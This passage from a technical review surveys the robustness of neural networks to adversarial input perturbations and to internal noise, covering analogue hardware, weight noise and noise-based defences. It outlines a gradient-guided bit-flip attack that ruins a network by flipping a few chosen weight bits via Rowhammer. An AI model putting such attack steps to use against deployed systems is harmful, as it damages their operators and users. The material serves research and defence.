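3. Use projected gradient descent to make the network see a cat, with a change of L2 length at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10.
4. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
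5. Repeat this for the whole training set, and train a new network from scratch on the result.
6. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog and bird.

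| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10%. The fixed rule is the harder test because it gives every visible dog in the training set the label "cat". A network that learned from visible shapes would therefore call every dog in the test set a cat and get almost nothing right. The actual network scored 43.7%, so the perturbations must carry information that networks use to recognize real cats. The theory that adversarial examples are accidents of one network's boundary cannot explain this result.

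Adversarial examples may also transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data can learn the same fragile patterns, and a perturbation that alters those patterns will fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these images.

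A companion experiment removed the fragile patterns from the training data. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. Ordinary training on the adjusted images gave 85.4% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy at an L2 limit of 0.5 was 21.9%, compared with 0% when training on the original images. Changing only the data thus produced some robustness, but less than a third of the 70.9% robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved.

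### Replies to the feature account

Gabriel Goh objected in 2019 that traces of visible features might leak into the randomly relabelled images, and showed that a network could get a little accuracy from them. This objection does not apply to the fixed-rule version, where such traces point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples designed not to transfer, and found that a network could not learn to classify real images from them. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist. They claim that fragile features are sufficient to cause vulnerability, which allows for other causes.

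Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common the two types are. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an adversarial example also changed the copies' predictions. If it did, they concluded that the attack had altered a pattern in the data; otherwise, they called the example an adversarial bug, a blind spot of one particular network.

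The two types of adversarial example respond differently to everyday image changes. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured CIFAR-10 images attacked at 16/255. After these changes, the network still gave the attacker's label to 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples. It did so for only 3.9% of examples built not to transfer, and returned to the correct answer for 85.7% of them. Weak attacks on ordinary networks produced many bugs, while stronger ones mostly altered shared patterns. Adversarial training protected against both types.

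The copies in their test share a design as well as training data, so a sensitivity caused by the design could appear in more than one copy and be mistaken for a feature of the data.

### Sensitivity before training

Theorems about untrained networks show that a network's design alone can create this sensitivity. Earlier proofs covered fully connected networks with random weights. In 2025 Amit Daniely extended them to convolutional networks, but the perturbations were larger than necessary and the proof gave no method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) removed both limitations. It proves that for an input x with n values, most of them not close to zero, a single gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√n changes the sign of a random convolutional network's output with probability at least 95%.

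The gradient hardly changes over a step long enough to flip the sign of the network's output, as in Bubeck and colleagues' proof for two-layer networks. The main new step is a bound on how much a random convolutional layer can stretch its input. Daniely and Mehalel assume a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness assumption excludes the ReLU, although they expect a similar proof to work for it.

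De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved that in very wide random networks the decision boundary is at least about ‖x‖/√n from an input x with n dimensions, apart from logarithmic factors, so much smaller perturbations would not change the answer. A typical CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 30, which gives a distance of roughly 0.5 if the unknown constant is near 1. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 0.33 on a trained network. De Palma and colleagues also proved that moving an image in a fixed direction chosen independently of the network usually leaves the answer unchanged over a constant fraction of the image's length. The contrast between noise and attack therefore exists before training.

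De Palma and colleagues trained networks to separate odd from even digits and found that these distances stayed about the same for real MNIST images. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, training shortened them by a factor of roughly three. Ordinary training thus fails to remove the sensitivity that comes from a network's design, but adversarial training can reduce it, producing networks of the same design with much larger distances.

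### Larger images

The random-network theorems predict that the L2 length of the minimal perturbation stays constant as image resolution increases, because the image's own L2 length grows with √n. The mean squared change per value should therefore fall as 1/n. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits suggest instead that the change per value stays constant, because neighbouring pixels carry the same information.

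Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested how image resolution affects robustness, using pictures of seeds, pictures of food, and generated images for which the networks had to identify the generator. They reduced the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, using four designs with and without defences. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

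Larger images were easier to attack in all three collections. As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the mean squared change required fell about sixfold for food images and 23-fold for generated images. The number of values rose 39-fold, so the results lie between the two predictions. But the L2 length of the perturbation for food images grew from about 2.0 to 5.2. The effect of resolution on robustness therefore depends on whether one measures the total change or the change per value.

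The network's input size does not explain all of the effect. The CLIP encoder in the study resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, yet for food pictures, the change per value required to fool the undefended CLIP model still fell more than sixfold as the pictures grew. An attacker with a larger picture has more values to adjust, even though the encoder always receives the same number. The experiments also cannot separate the effect of dimension from that of detail, since a larger version of a photograph contains fine patterns that the smaller one lacks.

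### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues proposed that the important quantity is the dimension of a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as cat or truck. They define this manifold as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change it to raise the probability of the class, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 0.9.

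They then measure how many directions the samples spread over. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along their D principal directions, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is 3 for three directions with equal variance, and about 1.5 if the variances are 8, 1 and 1. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The corresponding figures for ImageNet were over 130,000 dimensions for an ordinary network and about 20 for the photographs.

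Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, with about 250 dimensions for the most robust. Noise images also had to move further to reach these manifolds. For nearly all networks and classes, the samples looked like noise to people, but in one highly robust network, the classes with the smallest manifolds (ratios of 80 to 140) produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses.

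A simple model links dimension to distance. Replace the manifold with an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions, and place it and an image at random in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance between them is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big)^2$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 in each direction. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no thickness, the image must cross the whole gap. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid's own extent covers some or all of it. In simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

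These correspond to lengths of about 22 and 7. Attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks need a perturbation of length about 0.33, so the model reproduces the trend but leaves a factor of about 20 unexplained. The predicted distance also depends as much on the radii as on the dimension. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with tiny radii would be almost as far away as a single point.

### How much the dimension figures prove

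Part of the result comes from the sampling method. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, and a million images of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063. If a small change is enough to make a network confident, the samples remain almost the same noise and keep its dimension. The figure of 3,060 therefore mostly reflects how close an ordinary network's classes are to any noise image, and the correlation between dimension and distance is partly a product of the method. The figure of 250 is more informative, because those samples started from the same noise and ended up in a much lower-dimensional set.

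The threshold of 0.9 is also harder for robust networks to reach. Ordinary networks often give the correct class a probability of at least 0.95, but robust ones typically give it only 0.6 to 0.7 on the test images they classify correctly. The robust networks' manifolds therefore leave out many ordinary photographs, and a stricter threshold could make a manifold smaller even if the network were no more robust.

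A second estimate of dimension, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the ordinary network and about 20 for photographs. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with dimension, so its figures for networks are lower bounds. Underestimating the networks' dimension makes the gap between networks and photographs look smaller, so it does not weaken Salvatore and colleagues' claim that the gap is large. The ranking of networks is less certain, although it stayed the same as they added samples.

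The greatest weakness is that all the evidence across networks is correlational. The 18 networks differ in size, training data and loss function, and none was trained specifically to have a smaller manifold. Adversarial training could increase the distance to the boundary and, as a side effect, shrink the manifold.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

Several of these explanations can be true together. A network may start with the sensitivity that the random-network theorems describe, and ordinary training may then tie that sensitivity to fragile patterns that predict the label, which would produce a large perceptual manifold. Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile features alone would not explain why robust networks compress the entire manifold. But a network that has stopped responding to thousands of fragile patterns has fewer ways to reach a confident prediction, so the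 loss of those features could also compress the manifold.

Adversarial training usually makes networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. This conflicts with the strong form of the geometric account, which holds that a small error rate is enough to keep the boundary close. If that were true, networks could become robust only by making fewer mistakes on clean images.

The feature account predicts that ordinary training on data without fragile patterns should produce a robust network. Crawford and colleagues repeated the 2019 companion experiment and measured a robust accuracy of 2.0% at an L∞ limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They also found fragile patterns in the supposedly robust images, so no one has yet tested the prediction cleanly.

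Training a network on random labels could separate the influence of its design from that of the data, because no pattern in such a training set predicts the label of a new image. If sensitivity comes mainly from design, this network should be about as easy to fool as a normally trained one. The feature account does not predict this. For perceptual manifolds, the decisive experiment would be to reduce their dimension directly, without using adversarial examples, and see whether robust accuracy rises.

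## Noise inside the network: activations and weights, 2017 to 2026

Internal noise disturbs a network's activations or weights instead of its input. Much of the research on it comes from people who want to run networks on hardware that computes only approximately.

### Sources of internal noise

A digital chip spends much of its energy moving weights from memory to a processor. An analogue in-memory chip avoids this by storing each weight as the electrical conductance of a small device. The current through the device equals voltage times conductance, so applying an input as a voltage multiplies it by the weight where the weight is stored. However, conductances are hard to set exactly and they drift. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) also lists noisy inputs, limited-precision converters and a finite number of conductance levels as sources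 of error.

*Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (Semenova, Porte and colleagues, 2019) based its noise model on measurements of a real optical network, which computes with light. Fluctuations in the network's laser disturbed all the neurons at once, its camera disturbed each neuron separately, and the device that modulated the light did both.

Digital hardware can also introduce errors, for example when radiation flips a stored bit. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes errors that get past error-correcting memory without warning. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors during training fade, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. The errors with the largest immediate effect are not always the most harmful.

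Rounding is a milder disturbance. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) found that rounding each weight to 8 bits lowered the accuracy of four ImageNet networks by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Engineers also add internal noise on purpose, as in dropout during training and in some defences against adversarial examples.

### The noisy neuron

Suppose a neuron i receives the outputs $y_j$ of the previous layer, and f is its activation function. With noise after the activation function, its output is

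$$y_i = x_i\big(1+\sqrt{2D_M}\,\xi_i^M\big) + \sqrt{2D_A}\,\xi_i^A, \qquad x_i = f\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\,y_j + b_i\Big)$$

Each ξ is a fresh Gaussian draw with mean 0 and variance 1. Noise of intensity D has variance 2D. The size of additive noise, the term with $D_A$, doesn't depend on the neuron's output, while multiplicative noise, the term with $D_M$, grows in proportion to it. Noise is uncorrelated if every neuron gets its own draw and correlated if all the neurons in a layer share one. Noise applied before the activation function acts on the weighted sum inside f rather than on the neuron's output.

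Whether noise is applied before or after the activation function matters a great deal for a sigmoid, $f(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, whose output always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron has a weighted sum of 4, and so an output of 0.98, and D is 0.1, which gives additive noise a standard deviation of 0.45. Additive noise of one standard deviation can lower the output to 0.53 if it is applied after the activation function. If it is applied before, it lowers the sum to 3.55 and the output only to 0.97. Multiplicative noise grows with the sum, so before the activation function it can lower the sum by 1.8 and the output to 0.90.

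### Noise that neurons share

Semenova and colleagues studied networks of linear neurons with two hidden layers of 200. Every connection into a neuron had a weight of 1/200, so each neuron received the average output of the previous layer. If the 200 neurons have independent noise with variance 2D, the noise in their average has variance 2D/200. If they share the same noise, averaging doesn't reduce it, and its standard deviation is about 14 times as large as in the independent case.

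Correlated noise did the most harm. The first and last layers were also sensitive, because the single input neuron passed its noise to all the others as shared noise, and no later layer averaged out the output neuron's noise. The signal-to-noise ratio fell slowly with depth, reaching half its value for a single hidden layer only after about 20 layers.

This ranking depends on the weights, which were all positive, as in the optical hardware. Shared noise ξ adds ξ times the sum of a neuron's incoming weights, and positive and negative weights can cancel. For example, weights of 0.5, −0.2 and −0.3 sum to zero, so shared noise has no effect. If the weights are independent and average zero, shared noise adds about as much variance as local noise of the same intensity. Ordinary training produces weights of both signs, so shared noise need not be the main danger in a trained network.

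Duque, Freire and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness*, trained networks to cancel correlated noise by penalising every neuron whose incoming weights did not sum to zero. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, correlated noise then had no visible effect on accuracy. Local noise cannot cancel this way, so they instead penalised large weights and pushed neurons towards the flat ends of the sigmoid, where a change in the sum barely alters the output. With a noise variance of 1, accuracy on MNIST fell by 4.77%, compared with 41.52% after standard training. This method also lowered noise-free accuracy from 98.06% to 95.62%.

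### How noise builds up through the layers

Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, added non-linear neurons to the theory. In a network with uniform weights, the variance S of the noise changes from layer n − 1 to layer n approximately as

$$S_n = \big[f'\big]^2\, S_{n-1}$$

where f′ is the slope of the activation function at the neuron's operating point. A slope below one shrinks the noise at every layer. They used a sigmoid with an adjustable maximum slope. When the maximum was 1, the variance stayed nearly constant through 12 layers. When it was 1.5, the variance grew quickly at first and then levelled off. Accumulation has a limit here because a sigmoid's output cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, however strong the noise at its input.

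Training makes the weights uneven and often large, which changes the rule. For local additive noise, the 2021 formula becomes

$$S_n \approx N\,\eta(W^n)\Big(2D + \overline{(f')^2}\;S_{n-1}\Big)$$

Here N is the number of neurons in the previous layer, η is the mean of the squared weights, and the bar marks an average over neurons. To stop the noise from growing, the product of Nη and the mean squared slope has to be below one; a slope below one is no longer enough. The predictions agreed well with simulations of three trained networks, one that recognised digits, one that recognised clothing and one that forecast a chaotic series.

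### Small MNIST networks in 2026

*Internal noise in deep neural networks* (Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova, 2026) compared the types of noise in trained sigmoid networks. The smallest network had one hidden layer of 20 neurons and classified 94.17% of MNIST test digits correctly without noise. Uncorrelated noise was added to its hidden layer after the activation function, and each result was averaged over ten runs.

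Additive noise had almost no effect up to D = 0.01, but accuracy fell to 31.6% at D = 1. Under multiplicative noise, accuracy began to fall only at about D = 0.1 and was 47.8% at D = 1. At D = 1, additive noise has a standard deviation of 1.41, which is more than the range of a sigmoid's output. The comparison favours multiplicative noise because that noise is scaled down by the neuron's output, which is between 0 and 1, so a neuron with an output of 0.02 receives almost none.

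Moving the noise to before the activation function raised accuracy substantially, especially for additive noise, and made multiplicative noise the more harmful type. Maksimov and colleagues describe the sigmoid as a non-linear filter. Its slope never exceeds 1/4, so it reduces the variance of weak noise at least 16-fold. The weighted sums also cover a much wider range than the outputs, so additive noise of a given intensity is smaller relative to the sums than to the outputs.

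They also replaced each noisy neuron with three copies and averaged the outputs, which cuts the variance of independent noise to a third. This helped in every case, and for additive noise before the activation function it brought accuracy almost back to its noise-free level.

### Why early layers do more harm

In networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, noise added after the activation function did the most damage in the first hidden layer and the least in the third. Maksimov and colleagues attribute this to the weights. In their trained network, Nη was 13.3 for the matrix after the first hidden layer, 17.0 for the next and 23.8 for the last. Because all three values are above one, they conclude that noise grows at every step and that noise added earlier has more steps to grow.

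This argument leaves out the sigmoid's slope, which the 2021 formula includes. Noise from the first hidden layer passes through two more layers of sigmoids before it reaches the logits, and each layer multiplies the variance by at most 1/16. The table gives the resulting variance at the logits as a multiple of 2D.

| Layer with the noise | Weights only | Weights and the largest possible slope |
|---|---|---|
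| First hidden | 13.3 × 17.0 × 23.8 ≈ 5,380 | 5,380 / 256 ≈ 21.0 |
| Second hidden | 17.0 × 23.8 ≈ 404 | 404 / 16 ≈ 25.3 |
| Third hidden | 23.8 | 23.8 |

With the slope included, the huge differences disappear, and noise in the first hidden layer should do the least harm of the three. The true figure for that layer should be even lower, because a sigmoid reaches its maximum slope of 1/4 only where its weighted sum is exactly zero. The same calculation gives at most 1.2, 2.2 and 6.8 for a wider network with hidden layers of 350, 250 and 200 neurons, but early noise did the most damage there too.

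The mean squares of the weights therefore do not explain the measured order. One possible reason is that the formula treats the disturbances in different neurons of the next layer as independent, although they all come from the same noisy neurons and may reinforce one another. Another is that the formula accounts for the noise but not the signal. At D = 1, noise from the first hidden layer gives the weighted sums in the second a standard deviation of about 5.2. A sum that should be 3 then comes out negative in 28% of draws, and later layers receive the wrong value. Noise in the last hidden layer disturbs the logits but does not affect any earlier processing.

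### Removing connections and disturbing weights

Damaging the weights can produce a similar pattern in a much larger network. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) took a trained AlexNet and damaged one layer at a time. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Before any damage, the network was correct on 79.1% of ImageNet images.

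Setting more than 70% of the connections to zero in any one of the upper convolutional or fully connected layers reduced this performance by less than 30%. The same damage to the first convolutional layer reduced it almost to the chance level of 0.5%. With half of a layer's connections removed, performance was at least 70.8% for the top three convolutional layers, 60.7% for the second layer and 26.9% for the first.

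Removing whole filters did more harm than removing the same share of connections at random. A filter that loses half its inputs can still respond to much of the pattern it detects. Removing 80% of the connections in two of the fully connected layers reduced performance by less than 5%, but the network had been trained with dropout in those layers, which prepares it for this kind of damage.

Cheney and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to every weight in a layer. Even when the noise was as large as the typical spread of the layer's weights, perturbing any layer above the second reduced performance by less than 6%. Random errors in many weights largely cancel in a neuron's sum, much as random changes to many pixels do. The first layer has fewer weights to average over, with 363 inputs per filter, and every later layer depends on its output.

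Sensitivity did not fall steadily with depth in every network. In VGG-16, the second convolutional layer was unexpectedly robust, with a loss of only 3.56% under noise of the same relative size.

### Training for noisy weights

The usual remedy for hardware noise is to train the network with similar noise. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) lists this and training with rounded weights as the common countermeasures for analogue chips. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) compares random noise in training with a worst-case alternative.

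In random-weight perturbation, each update adds Gaussian noise to the weights, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) replaces the random noise with a step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_w\,\text{loss}(w)}{\|\nabla_w\,\text{loss}(w)\|_2}$$

This is close to adversarial training with a one-step attack, but it perturbs the weights instead of the input. Both methods favour flat regions of the loss, where a small change in the weights has little effect on the loss.

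The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 under random weight noise of strength σ, scaled to the largest weight in each filter. Each figure is for the best training setting at that noise level. With ordinary training and no noise, the network scored 79.3%.

| Training | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| Random perturbation | 77.7% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
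| SAM | 79.1% | 76.8% | 66.5% | 53.6% |
| Random perturbation, growing during training | 78.3% | 77.0% | 72.4% | 65.3% |
| SAM, growing during training | 79.5% | 77.6% | 68.1% | 60.2% |

Training with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) worked better against weak noise, while training with random perturbation worked better against strong noise. Large SAM steps quickly led training into regions so flat that the gradient almost vanished before the network had learned enough. Starting with small perturbations and increasing them reduced this problem.

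It also helped to train with more noise than the network would later run with. When the later noise level was σ = 0.07, training at 0.07 gave 59.4% and training at 0.08 gave 61.4%. This difference is small compared with the variation between noise draws, but the same tendency appeared at σ = 0.03 and 0.05.

In simulations of two types of memory device, the advantage again depended on the size of the errors. With flash memory, whose errors were small, an ordinary network lost no accuracy and the best SAM network reached 80.8%. With resistive memory, whose errors were about ten times as large, the ordinary network fell to 65.6% and the best randomly perturbed one reached 74.3%.

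### Language models on analogue chips

*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared autoregressive and diffusion language models on a cluster of 16 analogue flash chips. The chips did the matrix multiplications inside the transformer layers, and digital hardware did the rest. Autoregressive models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and never revise it. Diffusion models start from masked text and fill in the most certain positions first. Arrows in the table run from the digital result to the on-chip result. Lower loss is better.

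| Size | Measure | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million weights | Loss | 3.412 → 3.451 | 3.465 → 3.494 |
| 125 million weights | Loss | 3.183 → 3.207 | 3.236 → 3.242 |
| 8 billion weights | Accuracy on school mathematics | 74.8% → 51.2% | 70.2% → 62.8% |

The diffusion models lost less performance than the autoregressive models at every size. Feng and colleagues tested whether this was because repeated passes average out the noise. Drawing new noise for each pass gave no consistent advantage over reusing the same noise, which counts against that explanation. Having a small diffusion model finalize tokens later, when more of the text was in place, considerably reduced the errors caused by noise. An autoregressive model finalizes each token immediately, so a wrong token affects everything that follows. The 8-billion-weight comparison is less controlled than the others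 because the two models had different training data and prompts.

Retraining can recover much of the accuracy lost to noise. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024), simulated analogue noise reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a reasoning task to 37.98%. Training a small set of additional weights under the noise raised it to 70.74%, about 15 points below the digital model's accuracy.

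### Bit flips chosen by an attacker

Random faults in stored weights have a deliberate counterpart. Rowhammer is an attack that reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Rakin and colleagues worked out which bits an attacker should flip in a network with 8-bit weights. Their search needs the weights and a small batch of images, and repeats three steps:

1. In each layer, use the gradient of the loss to find the bit whose change should do the most harm.
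2. Flip that bit, measure the loss on the batch, and restore it.
3. Permanently flip the bit from the layer where the loss rose most.

Flipping 13 chosen bits out of the 93 million in a ResNet-18's weights reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is chance level. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. The leading bit of an 8-bit weight is worth −128, so flipping it can turn 5 into −123. Weights stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers are even more vulnerable. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.01 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, and one such flip in a random weight was enough to ruin the network.

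Training with one flipped bit in every batch did not help, because too many other vulnerable bits remained. The attack has since become more practical. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated Rowhammer on an NVIDIA graphics processor and reduced model accuracy by up to 80%. *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single chosen flip can bring a large language model's accuracy close to zero. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), flipping bits selected on language models at least halved the accuracy of vision-language models containing those language models, without a new search for vulnerable bits.

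Random bit flips are usually harmless, but not always. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped each bit of OPT-125M's 8-bit layer weights with probability 0.0003, which gives roughly 200,000 flips per trial. Most of the 500 trials left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) ruined it. In some of those, flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the failure. If every failure had come from one such bit, about 180 critical bits among some 680 million would account for the rate, few enough that an average over random faults can easily miss them.

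### From small networks to large ones

The benefit of averaging seems to carry over best. The widest MNIST networks withstood noise better than the narrow ones, and *HPD* (2025) found the same tendency in Mamba language models, where larger models degraded less as weight noise increased. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from about 36 to 45 in the smallest model (130 million weights) as the noise rose to a standard deviation of 0.05.

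Disturbing early layers does not always do more harm than disturbing later ones. In the 130-million-weight Mamba model, the last blocks were the most sensitive. Where deliberately chosen bit flips do the most damage also depends on the network's design. Twenty flips in the first layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy to 10.06%, while twenty in the last layer left it at 84.61%. In ResNets, the most damaging bits were spread across the layers. ResNets have connections that skip layers, so a disturbance does not have to pass through every layer.

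The limit on noise accumulation also depends on the sigmoid. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when active and no maximum output, so it neither shrinks nor caps the noise it passes on. The analyses of small classifiers also cover only one answer per image, whereas a language model may produce hundreds of tokens in a row. A disturbance that barely changes the model's average loss can still spoil a long calculation.

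## Whether robustness at the input and robustness inside go together

Adversarial images can defeat a network that runs well on noisy hardware. This doesn't show that networks are more fragile at the input than inside, because the two cases differ both in where the disturbance occurs and in whether it is adversarial or random. The table separates these two factors. The input figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies from *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, and the interior figures come from Rakin, He and Fan's bit-flip attack on an ImageNet network.

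| Place | Random | Chosen by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Input: changes of up to 8/255 per value | 94.4% → 91.3% | 94.4% → 1.3% |
| Interior: flipped bits in the weights | Less than 1 point lost with 100 flips | 69.8% → 0.1% with 13 flips |

The rows use different networks and different measures of size, so the table cannot show whether networks are more fragile at the input or inside. Within each row, a deliberately chosen disturbance causes almost total failure, while a random one causes only a small loss. Most of the apparent difference between input and interior comes from comparing chosen disturbances with random ones.

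### The same gap in a layer of 512 units

Suppose the last hidden layer has 512 units with activations h, and the network's score is w · h. A disturbance η of length r does most harm when it points along w, where it changes the score by r‖w‖. In a random direction it typically changes the score by only

$$\frac{r\,\|w\|}{\sqrt{512}} \approx 0.044\; r\,\|w\|$$

The √d law applies here too, with d counting hidden units instead of input values. If w has length 2 and the score is 3 above the threshold, a chosen disturbance of length 1.5 changes the answer. A random one needs a length of about 34, which moves a typical unit by 1.5. The gap narrows in smaller layers, to a factor of about 4.5 with 20 hidden units.

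### How internal disturbances differ from input changes

Earlier layers transform an input change before it reaches a hidden layer. If they stretch one direction fivefold and shrink another to a twentieth, an input change of length 0.5 can move the activations by 2.5 along the first but only 0.025 along the second. Noise added directly to the activations affects both directions equally. It can also change the output of a ReLU unit that is firmly off, which a small input change would leave at zero. The later layers may therefore be very sensitive in a direction along which small input changes barely move the activations, if at all.

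Two networks that compute the same function are equally robust at the input, but they can differ in how robust they are to noise inside. For example, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 in a ReLU network and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The activations between the two layers become ten times as large, so noise of a fixed size added to them has a tenth of the effect on the next layer. This rescaling gives no protection from noise that grows in proportion to the activations.

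Internal noise often takes a new value on each run, while an adversarial image stays the same. In the example with 512 units, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 per unit gives the score a standard deviation of 3. Averaging 50 runs reduces this to 0.42 but does not reduce the effect of a fixed change in the input. In a non-linear network, averaging reduces the fluctuation but may not restore the output the network would give without noise. For example, a ReLU whose weighted sum is exactly zero outputs zero, but if noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the sum, its expected output is 0.40, and averaging more runs does not bring it back to zero.

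Errors in stored weights may stay the same between runs, and one set of errors affects every image the network processes. A particularly harmful set of random errors can lower accuracy on the whole test set, whereas an attacker usually has to compute a new input perturbation for each image.

### Randomised layers as a defence

Training under internal noise might also help against adversarial images if it makes a network less sensitive in general. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, tested this by adding Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer, with a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first and 0.1 before the rest. They added the noise during both training and use, and averaged 50 runs to get the final answer.

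They attacked a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with Carlini and Wagner's method, adapting its objective to the random layers. At one setting of the constant c, which weights misclassification against distance, the defended network had 86.1% accuracy and an undefended one had 8.9%. At a stronger setting, the figures were 34.8% and 2.2%. The same c can lead to perturbations of different lengths on different networks, so these figures are not robust accuracies at a fixed radius.

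When Liu and colleagues added the noise layers at test time to a network trained without noise, it classified only about 20% of unaltered images correctly, even with averaging over multiple runs. Its later layers had not been trained on the shifted activations. For the network trained with noise, averaging 50 runs raised accuracy by about eight percentage points under weaker attacks. Under the strongest attacks, averaging gave lower accuracy than a single run, probably because most of the noisy runs were already wrong and averaging made a wrong answer more likely.

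*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) compared many defences that perturb the input, the activations or the weights. These defences gave almost no protection against adaptive attacks unless the network had been trained with the perturbation. One defence, which compresses images, kept accuracy as high as 50% against attacks that ignored the compression, but accuracy fell to 0% when the attack approximated gradients through it.

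Dziedzic and Krishnan also attacked the Random Self-Ensemble design with PGD, averaging each gradient over ten draws of the noise. This lowered its accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and using more draws had little further effect. Part of the original protection therefore came from unreliable gradients. The rest may be real, but they concluded that even the averaged gradients were not fully useful.

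Noise in the activations worked better than noise in the weights. Weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 did not improve robustness, and at 0.02 a network trained without noise did no better than guessing. Training with noise allowed a standard deviation of 0.07, which improved robustness but lowered accuracy on clean inputs. Dziedzic and Krishnan point out that a network has about ten times as many activations as weights, and that the activations also vary about ten times as much, so more noise can be added to them.

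#### Learning how much noise to add

He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, learned the noise level during training. In their main version, they added Gaussian noise to each weight, with a standard deviation equal to that of the layer's weights times a factor α, learned separately for each layer. Ordinary training drove every factor below 0.01, because noise makes the training images harder to fit. With adversarial training, five early layers kept factors between about 0.05 and 0.77, while the others stayed close to zero.

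The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255. The last column shows the noise-trained network with its noise switched off.

| Network | Adversarial training alone | With weight noise | Noise switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |

Without the noise, the learned weights in both versions of ResNet-20 were less robust than those from plain adversarial training. The gain depended on noise during the attack, which could mean either that the random classifier was more robust or that the noise made the attack weaker. In ResNet-56, a small gain remained without the noise.

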